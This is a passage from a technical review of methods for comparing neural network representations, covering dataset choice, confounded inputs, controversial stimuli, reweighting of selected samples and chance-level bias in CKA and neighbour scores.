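The training objective had the largest effect on consistency. Scores between self-supervised models kept their relative positions best, and scores between image-text and supervised models kept them worst. Model size mattered less, and whether a model was a transformer or a convolutional network hardly mattered. The paper suggests that labels and captions push models toward particular semantic categories, and that the resulting features work less well on datasets without those categories.

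They also mention that they may have read the self-supervised models at a point further from the models' training task, so part of the effect attributed to the objective could come from the choice of location. The objective is also confounded with the training data, since only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets. A check with six individual models, covering two architectures and all three objectives, gave the same overall pattern. This makes architecture and size unlikely explanations, but does less to rule out training data.

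Three datasets agreed with few others: FGVC Aircraft (aircraft photos), Diabetic Retinopathy (retinal photographs of patients with diabetes) and PatchCamelyon (microscope images of tissue). The paper attributes this to their unusual visual structure. ImageNet, probably the most common choice for a study with only one dataset, was also inconsistent with other datasets, though less so, especially with the low-resolution images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

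Ciernik and colleagues conclude from these results that whether the Platonic representation hypothesis holds depends on the dataset. On the single-domain and structured datasets, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, and no two accurate models had very different ones. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite dissimilar representations. Their study compared only vision models, so it doesn't directly test convergence between images and text.

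### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Scores on inputs far from a model's training data can be hard to interpret, although such inputs are an obvious choice for a demanding test. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models on molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the 3D coordinates of atoms, others take molecules written as strings of characters, and a few are general language models.

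Most of the models that take coordinates as input were trained on structures from OMat24, a dataset of materials. On these structures, models that predicted energies more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model. The representations of weak models differed from those of strong models and from one another. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts this pattern.

The models were then tested on OMol25, a dataset of molecules that were often large and unfamiliar to most of the models. Nearly all the models performed poorly, and their representations became very similar, collapsing to a form that leaves out much of the information needed to describe such molecules. The high similarity came from shared gaps in what the models had learned.

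The models agreed more about each input's nearest neighbors (local alignment) on the familiar materials, but more about the overall layout (global alignment) on the unfamiliar molecules. On familiar inputs, the most similar models were those with the same training data, while on unfamiliar inputs they were those with the same architecture.

Because the familiar inputs were materials and the unfamiliar ones were molecules, some of the change could come from the kind of matter rather than from unfamiliarity. Testing unfamiliar materials would help separate the two. Until then, it seems wise to report how well the models perform on each source alongside the similarity score. High similarity between two models is evidence that they have learned the same thing if both are accurate, but not if both fail.

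### Natural and controlled inputs

Sources also differ in how much control the researcher has over their content. In ordinary photos, an animal's shape and texture are linked, which can hide differences between models. Suppose one model represents only an animal's shape and another only its texture. Given two ordinary photos of cats and two of elephants, both models group the cats together and the elephants together, so RSA and linear CKA both give a similarity score of 1.

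The researcher can separate the features by using four edited images that combine each shape with each texture. The first model now groups the images by shape and the second groups them by texture:

| Pair of images | Distance in shape model | Distance in texture model |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape, different texture (2 pairs) | 0 | 1 |
| Different shape, same texture (2 pairs) | 1 | 0 |
| Both different (2 pairs) | 1 | 1 |

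The correlation between the two lists of distances is −0.5, and linear CKA is 0. The models are the same as before, but the new images show a difference between them that the photos did not.

Some such confounds are harder to notice than shape and texture. Muttenthaler and colleagues give an example from brain research, where the spatial frequencies in a natural image correlate with the distance and category of its objects. If a brain area responds differently to two sets of photos, any of these properties could be responsible.

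Results from simple, controlled inputs, on the other hand, may not carry over to complex ones. Neuroscientists first studied the retina with plain bars and gratings, but some retinal cells respond to an object moving against a moving background, which no experiment with a single grating could have revealed. Similarly, reading a long, continuous text may involve different processes from reading the short passages common in experiments.

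Natural datasets can also be too simple to reveal the full structure of a representation. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, compared 37 vision and language models with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. They found two routes through the visual areas of the brain, one for the layout of scenes and one for people and animals. In two other image collections, they found the same brain areas, but the full two-route pattern appeared only with images rich in scenes and social content.

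Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend adding controlled stimuli, making the dataset as diverse as possible, and testing on categories held out from the main analysis. If natural and controlled inputs give different scores, averaging the scores would hide that difference, which is the most informative result.

### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two networks can get a high similarity score without having learned anything in common. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two scrambled versions of the network by adding random noise to every weight, then compared the first layers of these versions on 20 small photos. The similarity score, linear CKA, was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on similar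 photos, although those two should have had much more in common.

This happens because photos with similar pixels usually have similar representations in an early layer, even if the weights are random. Both networks' similarity tables therefore partly reflect the same similarities between the raw photos.

Cui and colleagues proposed removing the copied part by regression. Let K⁰ be the table of similarities between the raw inputs and K the table for one network. They write

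K = αK⁰ + R

and choose the number α that makes the squared entries of the remainder R as small as possible. They do the same for the other network and then compare the two remainders. (For CKA, they first adjust each remainder so that it is a valid similarity table.) The correction reduced the score of the scrambled networks from 0.99 to 0.43, and that of the related networks from 0.95 to 0.72, which puts them in the expected order.

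The correction also made results more consistent across datasets. Researchers made six copies of a network with increasing amounts of noise, so they knew how the copies should rank in similarity to the original. They compared the networks on 19 versions of the same photos, each corrupted differently, such as by blur or altered contrast. Ordinary CKA reliably separated neighboring copies in 18% of cases and corrected CKA in 29%, which is an improvement but still a low success rate.

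The method assumes that similarity between inputs contributes proportionally to the network's table. It helped mainly in early layers. In later layers, neither version of CKA could reliably distinguish trained networks from random ones. The correction can also remove real agreement between two networks that have both learned to preserve some similarity in the inputs because it is useful. It seems best to report the corrected score alongside the original.

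Inputs can also distort a comparison in the opposite way, by making equivalent networks look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show this with a network of four units that represents a direction on a circle. The units' preferred directions are 90° apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The only free parameter is the angle φ by which the whole set of preferred directions is rotated.

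Take four inputs, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. For φ between 0° and 90°, the similarity between two adjacent inputs, measured as the sum of the products of their activations, is

sin φ × cos φ

If φ is 0°, each input activates a single unit, and adjacent inputs have a similarity of 0. If φ is 45°, each input activates two units, at about 0.71 each. Adjacent inputs then share one active unit, and their similarity is 0.5. A weighted sum of the activations gives the input's direction exactly in both cases, so neither version has lost any information. Yet linear CKA between them is only 0.82.

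If the researcher had used only the inputs at 0° and 180°, their similarity would have been 0 for every φ, and the two versions would have looked identical. The choice of test inputs can therefore hide or exaggerate the effect.

The paper proves a general version of this result. If turning all the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, then turning the network's preferences with them doesn't affect how well the network can support any task that treats all directions alike. But the similarity table stays the same only if the change amounts to a rotation of the representations, and in many networks it doesn't. The paper reports the same effect in networks trained on images. The equivalence fails if some directions matter more than others, as in a task that depends on which way up an object is.

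*Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes a related problem, in which variation irrelevant to the networks' task dominates RSA. Networks that do the same job can then appear arbitrarily different, and the paper proves similar results for linear CKA. A low score is therefore rather weak evidence that two networks work differently. Adding more datasets helps with ordinary variation between datasets, but it won't necessarily help with any of these distortions, because they can push the score in the same direction on every dataset.

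### Treating datasets as a random sample

Clark (1973) made a statistical objection to research on language that is similar to Brunswik's complaint that psychologists sampled people but not situations. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, he criticized analyses that treat the people in an experiment as a sample but the words they respond to as the only words of interest. Such analyses treat words as a "fixed effect" when they should treat them as a "random effect", meaning a sample from a larger population.

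Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the difference with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain area responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. An analysis that ignores variation between words supports only the first title, though almost any researcher would prefer the second.

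The same mistake is easy to make with datasets. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models A and B are more alike than models C and D. On each of five datasets, she computes the similarity score for both pairs and subtracts the second from the first:

| Dataset | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.06 |

The mean difference is 0.046. Suppose each dataset has thousands of images, so each difference has a standard error of 0.01. If the researcher considers only the uncertainty from sampling images, the standard error of the mean is 0.01/√5, or about 0.0045, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.037 to 0.055, well above zero.

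This interval is valid for these five datasets. To generalize to other datasets, the researcher has to use the variation between them. The five differences have a standard deviation of 0.052, so the standard error of their mean is 0.052/√5, or about 0.023. For five values, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side:

0.046 ± 2.78 × 0.023, or about −0.02 to 0.11

The interval includes zero, so the results are compatible with no difference on average. More images from the same five datasets would hardly narrow the interval. With eight datasets in total, it would exclude zero if the mean and standard deviation stayed the same. The difference on a single new dataset is harder to predict than the average, and by the usual formula it could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.11 to 0.20.

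Many studies also generalize over models, for instance by claiming that self-supervised models in general are more alike than supervised ones. With n models and m datasets, and every model tested on every dataset, the variance of an average result has roughly the form

V(models)/n + V(datasets)/m + V(residual)/(n × m)

Adding models does not reduce the middle term. For similarity scores this is only approximately true, because each score involves two models. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons* explains how to fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates both kinds of variation at once.

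Ignoring the middle term can make false positives much more common. In simulations from Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that ignored one source of variation gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. Westfall and colleagues reanalyzed real brain-imaging data and found that the standard method had inflated test statistics by 50% to 200% in most of the datasets. In their simulations, the inflation grew with more participants and shrank with more stimuli. A study of 64 models on three datasets is like one with many participants and few stimuli, so it would be prone to the larger inflation.

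The wider interval assumes that the five datasets are independent random draws from a population of datasets and, because there are so few, that the differences are roughly normally distributed. But nobody has a list of all possible datasets to draw from, and researchers tend to use the ones that are popular and easy to download. Popular datasets may have more in common than others, which would make the interval too narrow.

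Datasets are also unlikely to be independent of one another. Three of the 23 datasets in the study by Ciernik and colleagues are subsets of ImageNet, which is itself one of the 23. Scores agreed more closely between datasets in the same category than between datasets in different categories, so five collections of everyday photos would count as fewer than five independent samples of images in general.

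Others have questioned whether Clark's remedy is always necessary. Seminar slides by Schuurman (2011) summarize a reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who pointed out that experimenters often match the words in different conditions instead of drawing them at random. Careful matching removes much of the bias. The example above has this advantage because both pairs of models are given the same datasets, so if a dataset raises all scores equally, its effect cancels out when the researcher subtracts. The interval then reflects only variation in the difference.

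Not every study needs to treat its sources as random. If the strata cover the whole target population, as English prose, code and other languages might for the office assistant, there are no other sources to generalize to. The uncertainty then comes only from sampling inputs within each stratum, so the narrower interval is correct.

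## Selecting inputs on which models agree or disagree

A random sample of the target population works well for estimating an average, but it can be a poor way to tell two models apart. Suppose models A and B predict people's answers to yes-or-no questions about pictures. They make the same prediction for 95% of pictures, and A is right on 70% of the rest. A random sample of 200 pictures would contain about ten on which the models differ, and A would be right on about seven of those. A model with no real advantage would be right on at least seven of the ten about 17% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that A is better. If the researcher instead picks 200 pictures on which the models differ, A would be right on about 140, which would almost never happen by chance.

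The selected sample is deliberately unrepresentative. A leads B by 40 percentage points on the selected pictures but by only 2 points in the population. Researchers also select inputs to find out what agreement between models depends on. For example, they can compare images that produce high agreement with images that produce low agreement and look for what distinguishes the two groups.

### When more random inputs don't help

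Researchers who study brains and behavior often have trouble distinguishing models using ordinary inputs. According to *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), networks with very different architectures and training now match recordings of brain activity about equally well.

Collecting more data of the same kind may not separate competing models. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, started from 4.5 million human judgments in which people saw three photos of objects and picked the odd one out. They fitted 20 vision models to these judgments by stretching and recombining each model's features. In each simulation, they used one fitted model to generate artificial judgments, refitted all 20 models to those from scratch, and checked whether the model that had generated the data predicted best. With 4.2 million randomly drawn triplets of photos,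 it came first in fewer than 80% of simulations, and with 100,000 triplets in fewer than half. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. One version of CLIP repeatedly came first on data that other models had generated.

Much of the confusion came from the fitting, which can make different models resemble one another. Restricting the fitting made the right model easier to identify, but the models then predicted human judgments less well. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing stimuli on which the models disagree as one remedy.

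### Controversial faces

Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, had already tried this with judgments of faces. They compared six VGG-16 networks that had been trained differently. One classified objects in photos. Two identified faces, and two compressed and reconstructed faces. In each of these pairs, one network was trained on photographs and the other on synthetic faces. The sixth network took a synthetic face and estimated the settings of the graphics program that had produced it, a task called "inverse rendering".

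In each trial, a participant arranged six pairs of faces from identical to maximally different. A network's prediction for a pair was the squared distance between its vectors for the two faces, and its score was the rank correlation with the participant's order. Ninety people took part, 30 for each of three sets of faces:

| Set | How the researchers chose the pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Drew faces at random from the face generator | No network beat all the others |
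| Systematic | In each trial, used one identical pair, one pair as far apart as their limits allowed, and four spaced evenly in between | No network beat all the others |
| Controversial | Adjusted the faces to make the networks' predictions differ | The inverse-rendering network beat all five others |

To make the controversial set, they treated each network in turn as if it were the correct model of human judgments, and adjusted the faces to maximize

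U = Σₘ p(m) × f(fit of m − fit of m's best rival)

Here p(m) is the prior probability that network m is the best model, which they set equal for all six. "Fit" is how well a network predicts the distances that m produces. Since m would predict its own distances perfectly, they used in its place a second copy of m, trained from a different random start. The function f(x) = −e^(−10x) heavily penalizes cases where a rival fits better than the second copy. If the rival is ahead by 0.1, closing that gap raises f by 1.72, while widening the second copy's lead from 0.1 to 0.2 raises f by only 0.23. The search therefore concentrates on networks that are still easy to confuse.

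The systematic set was a sensible design, and people judged it very consistently. All six networks scored close to the maximum possible given the differences between participants. A researcher with only this set might have concluded that all six were good models of face perception. A set of inputs can cover a wide range of distances and still not include ones on which the models disagree.

The same model also won on a second set of controversial stimuli, but it had an advantage because it had trained on the same generator that produced the test faces. Golan and colleagues noted this advantage, and described a score on such stimuli as a test statistic for comparing models, not an absolute benchmark.

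*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier comparison of neural networks with 864 participants and three kinds of faces, which were synthetic faces seen from the front, synthetic faces in varied poses, and photorealistic faces. Each kind had 12 random and 12 controversial sets. Using controversial sets mostly widened the differences between networks without changing their ranking. With varied poses, for example, the inverse-rendering network's lead over the reconstruction network trained on synthetic faces, measured on transformed correlations, grew from 0.07 on random sets to 0.31 on controversial ones.

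But the best-performing network depended on the kind of face. The inverse-rendering network was among the best on synthetic faces, while the network that had learned to identify people from photographs did best on photorealistic ones. Across all conditions, those two and the object-categorization network were statistically tied. Selecting controversial inputs within one population seems fairly safe for ranking models, but the ranking may not hold for another population.

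### Metamers, distortions and revealing groups

Controversial faces are restricted to images that look like faces, but Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) put no such restriction on their inputs in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input that differs from a natural one but produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network. To make one for a picture of a dog, they started with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels, keeping the network fixed, so that the activations at the chosen stage moved closer to those for the dog. Each later stage receives only the output of earlier ones, so a close match at one stage carries through to the network's final answer. They counted a metamer as successful only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of randomly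 paired natural inputs matched each other, and the network gave it the same label as the original.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard visual networks, people recognized fewer metamers from later stages and were near chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Other networks also generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers. Each network evidently treats as equivalent some inputs that people and other networks distinguish. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately perturbed images, made its metamers more recognizable to both people and other networks. The networks scored fairly similarly on standard comparisons with brain recordings, which did not reveal most of these differences.

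A metamer shows only that there is an image that this network treats like a picture of a dog and other networks don't. Such noise-like images would hardly ever appear in a collection of photographs, so two networks could have very different metamers and still agree on nearly every photograph.

A milder approach is to start from an ordinary photograph and change it slightly. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, search for two small distortions, u and v, that maximize the variance across models of

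log [ d(u) / d(v) ]

where d is a model's sensitivity to a distortion. One model might be three times as sensitive to u as to v, and another the reverse. In a test with four models of early vision, the chosen distortions spread the models apart, while random distortions gave all four similar ratios.

Researchers can also search existing images. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) looks for groups of images that one model places close together and another does not. For each image, the method ranks all the others by distance in each model, then divides the difference between each one's two ranks by the smaller rank. An image that ranks 1st in one model and 101st in the other scores 100, while one that ranks 500th and 600th scores only 0.2, because neither model places the two images close together. A clustering step then collects the strongest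 disagreements into small grids for people to inspect.

One experiment used two versions of a small network that reads handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, one 94% accurate and the other 98%. A standard method that looks for concepts in each version separately picked out nearly the same digits for both. The new method found groups of digits that the weaker version treated as similar and the stronger one did not.

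### Ranking images by how much models agree

Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, used selection for the other purpose, to learn what convergence depends on. They wanted to know whether pictures on which vision models agree with one another are also pictures on which vision models agree with language models. They used the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. Their method has five steps:

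1. **Record the representations.** They gave the pictures to four large vision transformers: MAE, DINOv2, CLIP, and a version of CLIP with further training on image classification. From each, they took the class token's vector in the second-to-last block.
2. **Make the tables comparable.** They centered each model's table, padded the shorter vectors with zeros so that all had 1,536 numbers, and rescaled each table so that its squared entries added up to 1.
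3. **Rotate the models into a shared space.** Generalized Procrustes analysis finds one rotation Tᵢ for each model's table Nᵢ, and one consensus table J, that together minimize Σᵢ ‖NᵢTᵢ − J‖². The usual procedure averages the tables, rotates each to fit the average as closely as possible, recomputes the average, and repeats until it settles.
4. **Measure each picture's dispersion.** For every picture, they measured the distance from each model's rotated vector to the consensus vector, then averaged the four distances.
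5. **Rank the pictures.** They sorted the pictures by dispersion and took a low-dispersion set, a high-dispersion set and a random set for comparison.

Suppose that, after rotation, four models' two-dimensional representations of one picture are (3, 1), (3, 3), (5, 1) and (5, 3). The consensus is (4, 2), and each model's representation is about 1.41 away from it. If their representations of another picture are (1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 0), the consensus is (1.5, 0) and each is 0.5 away, so the second picture has lower dispersion. The method allows only rotations and reflections because arbitrary stretching could create agreement that wasn't there.

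They then compared the vision models with 12 language models, using the hybrid of CKA and nearest neighbors with k = 10. Alignment was highest on the low-dispersion pictures, up to twice as high as on the random and high-dispersion ones. The largest gains were for DINOv2 and the further-trained CLIP. The pattern was the same when they ranked the pictures by the main direction of variation in the four distances, which is less sensitive to a single outlying model than the average is.

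In another test, removing only the quarter of the pictures with the highest dispersion raised alignment for every pairing of a vision model with a language model. Removing the quarter with the lowest dispersion reduced it. Neighbor-based scores can rise just because the set is smaller, but both reduced sets had 768 pictures, so size can't explain why alignment rose in one and fell in the other.

They also checked whether dispersion depends on which models are used. They left out each model in turn, rebuilt the consensus from the other three, and measured how far the omitted model was from it on each picture. This distance correlated with the other three models' dispersion at 0.21 for DINOv2, 0.26 for the further-trained CLIP, 0.33 for MAE and 0.43 for CLIP. Dispersion is therefore partly a property of the picture, but it accounts for only 4% to 18% of the variance in the omitted model's distance.

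Two of the four models are versions of CLIP, which learned from captions. The consensus may therefore already contain information from language, which complicates the main result. Repeating the selection with models trained only on images would be a cleaner test. The measure of dispersion also depends on the length of the vectors, so some pictures may have high dispersion only because their vectors are long. If two models' vectors for a picture differ by 30°, they are about 0.52 apart when both have length 1 but 1.04 apart when both have length 2.

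### What high-agreement inputs have in common

Hosseini and colleagues leave open which features make a picture low in dispersion. Saha, He and Khosla (2026) partly answer this in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, using a similar method on larger groups of models. Photos on which the vision models agreed tended to be clear, typical examples of their category, while those with low agreement were more often cluttered or ambiguous. Among six-word sentences, language models agreed most on those about everyday actions and places, and least on technical statements and fragments of web text. The best single predictor of agreement was how probable the sentence was as English, but the correlation was only 0.19 after accounting for other properties.

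For images, this pattern seems to come from training. The images on which convolutional networks agreed with one another were largely the same ones on which transformers agreed, whereas agreement scores from networks with random weights were mostly unrelated to those from trained networks.

If these findings hold more widely, a dataset of typical objects with plain captions will probably show more convergence than one of ambiguous scenes or specialist prose, even with the same models. This gives some support to Alexei Efros's complaint that captioned pictures are a favorable case for convergence.

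Agreement among models may also predict agreement with brains. In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Hosseini, Casto and colleagues divided a set of inputs into those on which models agreed and those on which they disagreed. As Saha and colleagues summarize it, the inputs on which models disagreed most were also those on which models and human brains diverged. Saha and colleagues object, however, that an input's label depended on which other inputs were in the set, so the same input could count as high-agreement in one set and low-agreement in another.

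They avoid this by learning the rotations on one set of inputs and scoring another. An input's score is the average cosine similarity between the models' rotated vectors for it, so it doesn't depend on what else is in the test set. Using this measure, they found little relation between the images on which different people's brain responses agree and those on which artificial models agree. This suggests that what makes an image produce agreement differs between networks and people. It doesn't contradict the 2024 result, which was about agreement between models and brains.

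### Estimating a population average from a selected sample

Researchers can use a selected sample to compare models, for instance to test whether one network predicts people's judgments better than another on inputs where the two disagree. They can also use it to show that certain inputs raise or lower agreement. They can't use it to estimate how similar two models are on average, because the selection changes how often each kind of input appears.

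Sometimes this can be corrected. Suppose that 90% of a population consists of common inputs, on which two models have an average score of 0.20, and 10% of rare inputs, on which they have an average score of 0.05. The population average is

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.185

A researcher who wants to study the rare inputs draws half of her sample from each group. Her plain average is 0.125, which is about a third too low. To correct it, she weights each input by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Common inputs get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and rare ones get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2:

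0.5 × 1.8 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.185

The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If scores vary equally within both groups, 1,000 inputs split evenly between them give an estimate about as precise as 610 inputs drawn in the population's proportions.

To reweight a sample, the researcher must know how likely each input was to be selected, and every kind of input must have had some chance of selection. If she had kept only the low-dispersion pictures, no weights could recover the models' similarity on the rest. Controversial faces and metamers usually can't be reweighted, because the search that produced them doesn't draw from a population with known probabilities.

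The calculation also assumes that each input has a score of its own. RSA and CKA use pairs of inputs, and changing the mix of inputs changes the mix of pairs even more:

| Kind of pair | Share in the population | Share in the half-and-half sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both common | 81% | 25% | 3.24 |
| One common, one rare | 18% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Both rare | 1% | 25% | 0.04 |

The researcher can't average one RSA score for the common inputs with another for the rare ones, because neither score includes pairs of one common and one rare input. She has to apply the weights to individual pairs before calculating the correlation. For CKA, she also has to use weighted averages when centering the columns.

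The mutual k-nearest-neighbor score is even harder to correct, because selection changes which neighbors an input has. A random sample of 1,000 inputs would contain about 100 rare ones, but the half-and-half sample contains 500. If a rare input's neighbors all come from its own group, its ten nearest neighbors are roughly the closest 10% of that group in the random sample and the closest 2% in the half-and-half sample. The two models might agree on the closest 10% but not on the closest 2%. Weighting the input's score afterward can't recover the neighbors that the input would have had in the random sample.

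One solution is to draw a gallery at random from the population and look up each selected input's neighbors only in that gallery, not among the other selected inputs. With the gallery fixed, each input's score doesn't depend on which other inputs were selected, so the weights of 1.8 and 0.2 work as before. The resulting estimate applies to a gallery of that size, so the researcher should report the size with the score.

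## Sample size and similarity by chance

Even a well-chosen sample can mislead if it is too small. When inputs are few and vectors are long, two unrelated representations can get a high similarity score. Maria Brbić, who heads a machine-learning laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL, questioned this in the university's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026). If two models are independent and untrained, she asked, "why should a metric report non-zero similarity?"

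### Where the extra similarity comes from

Linear CKA adds up the products of matching entries in the two models' similarity tables. Each table's diagonal holds every input's similarity with itself. These entries are large and positive in any model, so they raise the score whether or not the models agree about anything else. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) traces this bias to the diagonal terms.

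The effect is easiest to calculate for random data, where each of the two models has an activation vector of length d for each of n inputs, and every entry is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Such data are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction.

An input's similarity with itself is then the sum of d squares, which is about d. Its similarity with any other input is the sum of d products with random signs, which averages zero and has a typical size of √d. If d is 4,096, the diagonal entries are about 4,096, and the others are typically about 64 above or below zero.

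In the numerator of CKA, the diagonal contributes about n × d². The other products are negative as often as positive, so they roughly cancel. The denominator is about the sum of the squared entries in one table, since the two tables have similar totals. That sum is n × d² from the diagonal plus n(n − 1) × d from everything else. Ignoring the small effect of subtracting column averages,

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n(n − 1)d) = d / (d + n − 1) ≈ r / (1 + r)

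where r = d/n, the vector length divided by the number of inputs.

With 1,024 inputs and vectors of length 4,096, r is 4, and two unrelated models score about 0.80. With 40,960 inputs, r is 0.1 and they score about 0.09. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 inputs.

For vectors of different lengths a and b, with n inputs, the chance level is √[a/(a + n) × b/(b + n)], so widening a layer raises its chance similarity to every other layer. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) demonstrated this by comparing a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 units. Over that range, the chance level given by the formula rises from 0.07 to 0.71.

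They found the same problem in brain scans of people who had looked at 720 images. In one participant, the scans covered 839 points in the primary visual cortex but only 60 in a face-selective area. If the data were isotropic and random, that difference alone would give the visual cortex a score 2.6 times as high as the face-selective area's against any network layer. When the researchers shuffled the real brain responses so that each was paired with the wrong image, CKA with two image classifiers hardly fell.

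The bias also distorts comparisons between models that do share something. Suppose two isotropic representations partly overlap, so that their CKA over unlimited inputs would be c. On a finite sample, their CKA is about (r + c)/(1 + r). With r = 4, a pair with c = 0.25 scores 0.85 and an unrelated pair scores 0.80, so a true difference of 0.25 shrinks to 0.05. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score of such a pair approaches 1, whatever its true value, as the vectors get longer while the number of inputs stays fixed.

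### Why real representations behave differently

Real representations are not isotropic. They vary mostly in a fairly small number of directions, and the number of effective directions matters more than the number of units. A standard way to count them is the participation ratio:

γ = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λ's are the variances along the representation's principal directions. If 50 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, γ is 50. If one direction has half the variance and 4,095 others share the rest equally, γ is only about 4.

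With unequal variances, the same derivation gives γ in place of d, so two unrelated representations with the same participation ratio γ score about γ/(γ + n). For a layer of 4,096 units with a participation ratio of 50, the chance level on 1,024 inputs is about 0.05, whereas the isotropic formula gives 0.80. The isotropic formula is therefore closer to a worst case than to a correction researchers could subtract from a published score.

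Measured chance levels can be low. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compared models on 1,561 words and measured chance levels of linear CKA between 0.005 and 0.052. The formula gives those values for participation ratios of about 8 and 86. Width still matters in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared image models of different widths from the same family, using 1,024 pictures throughout. The correction each pair needed rose with the combined length of the two vectors, with a correlation of 0.88.

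### The neighbor score's chance level

The mutual k-nearest-neighbor score has a much simpler chance level. Each input has n − 1 possible neighbors, and each model picks k of them. If the two choices are unrelated, any neighbor in the first list has a chance of k/(n − 1) of being in the second. The expected score is therefore

k / (n − 1)

The chance level doesn't depend on the vector length. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, it is 0.0098 whether the layers have 100 units or 10,000.

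| Inputs | Linear CKA, 4,096 equal directions | Linear CKA, participation ratio of 50 | Neighbor score, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0098 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.0010 |
| 40,960 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

Because the chance level is known exactly, a researcher can rescale the score so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement remains 1. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does this by subtracting the chance level and dividing by one minus that level. For the five animal words in the first section, the score was 0.7 and chance was 0.5, so the rescaled score is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

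RSA needs such a correction less because it leaves out the diagonal and, as a correlation, subtracts the average distance. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, its score for unrelated data stayed near zero at every width.

### Shuffling the pairs

A permutation null gives a chance level for any score, without assumptions about the shape of the data. The researcher deliberately mismatches the inputs, so that model A's vector for "dog" might be paired with model B's vector for "jellyfish", and sees what the score does. Each model keeps exactly the vectors it had, so the shuffled comparison has the same widths and the same participation ratios as the real one. Gröger and colleagues use this procedure:

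1. Compute the score s on the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, leave the other alone, and recompute the score. Do this K times.
3. Put s and the K shuffled scores in one list and sort it from lowest to highest. For a 5% significance level, the threshold τ is the score at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up. If K is 200, that is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Compute the p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s, divided by K + 1.
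5. Rescale the score to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and replace it with 0 if it is negative.

They recommend at least 200 shuffles. This takes little computing, because shuffling only reorders the rows and columns of an existing similarity table. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for the neighbor score. If a study reports the best score from a search over layers, it has to repeat that search for every shuffle.

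The rescaling does more than remove an offset. In the isotropic example with r = 4, the partly overlapping models scored 0.85 and the chance level was 0.80. If we use the chance level as the threshold, the rescaled score is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which is the true value. (The actual threshold is slightly higher than the average shuffled score, so the result would be slightly lower.)

For linear CKA, the average over all possible shuffles also has an exact formula, √(gᴬ × gᴮ)/(n − 1), where gᴬ and gᴮ are the two models' participation ratios on the sample itself. For the five animal words these are 1.47 and 1.73, which gives a chance level of 0.40. The CKA of 0.90 is less impressive compared with that level, though five inputs are too few to rely much on either number.

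### When shuffling gives the wrong answer

The permutation null assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the two models are unrelated, every pairing of their vectors is as likely as the observed one. This assumption is reasonable for inputs drawn independently, but not for inputs that come in groups.

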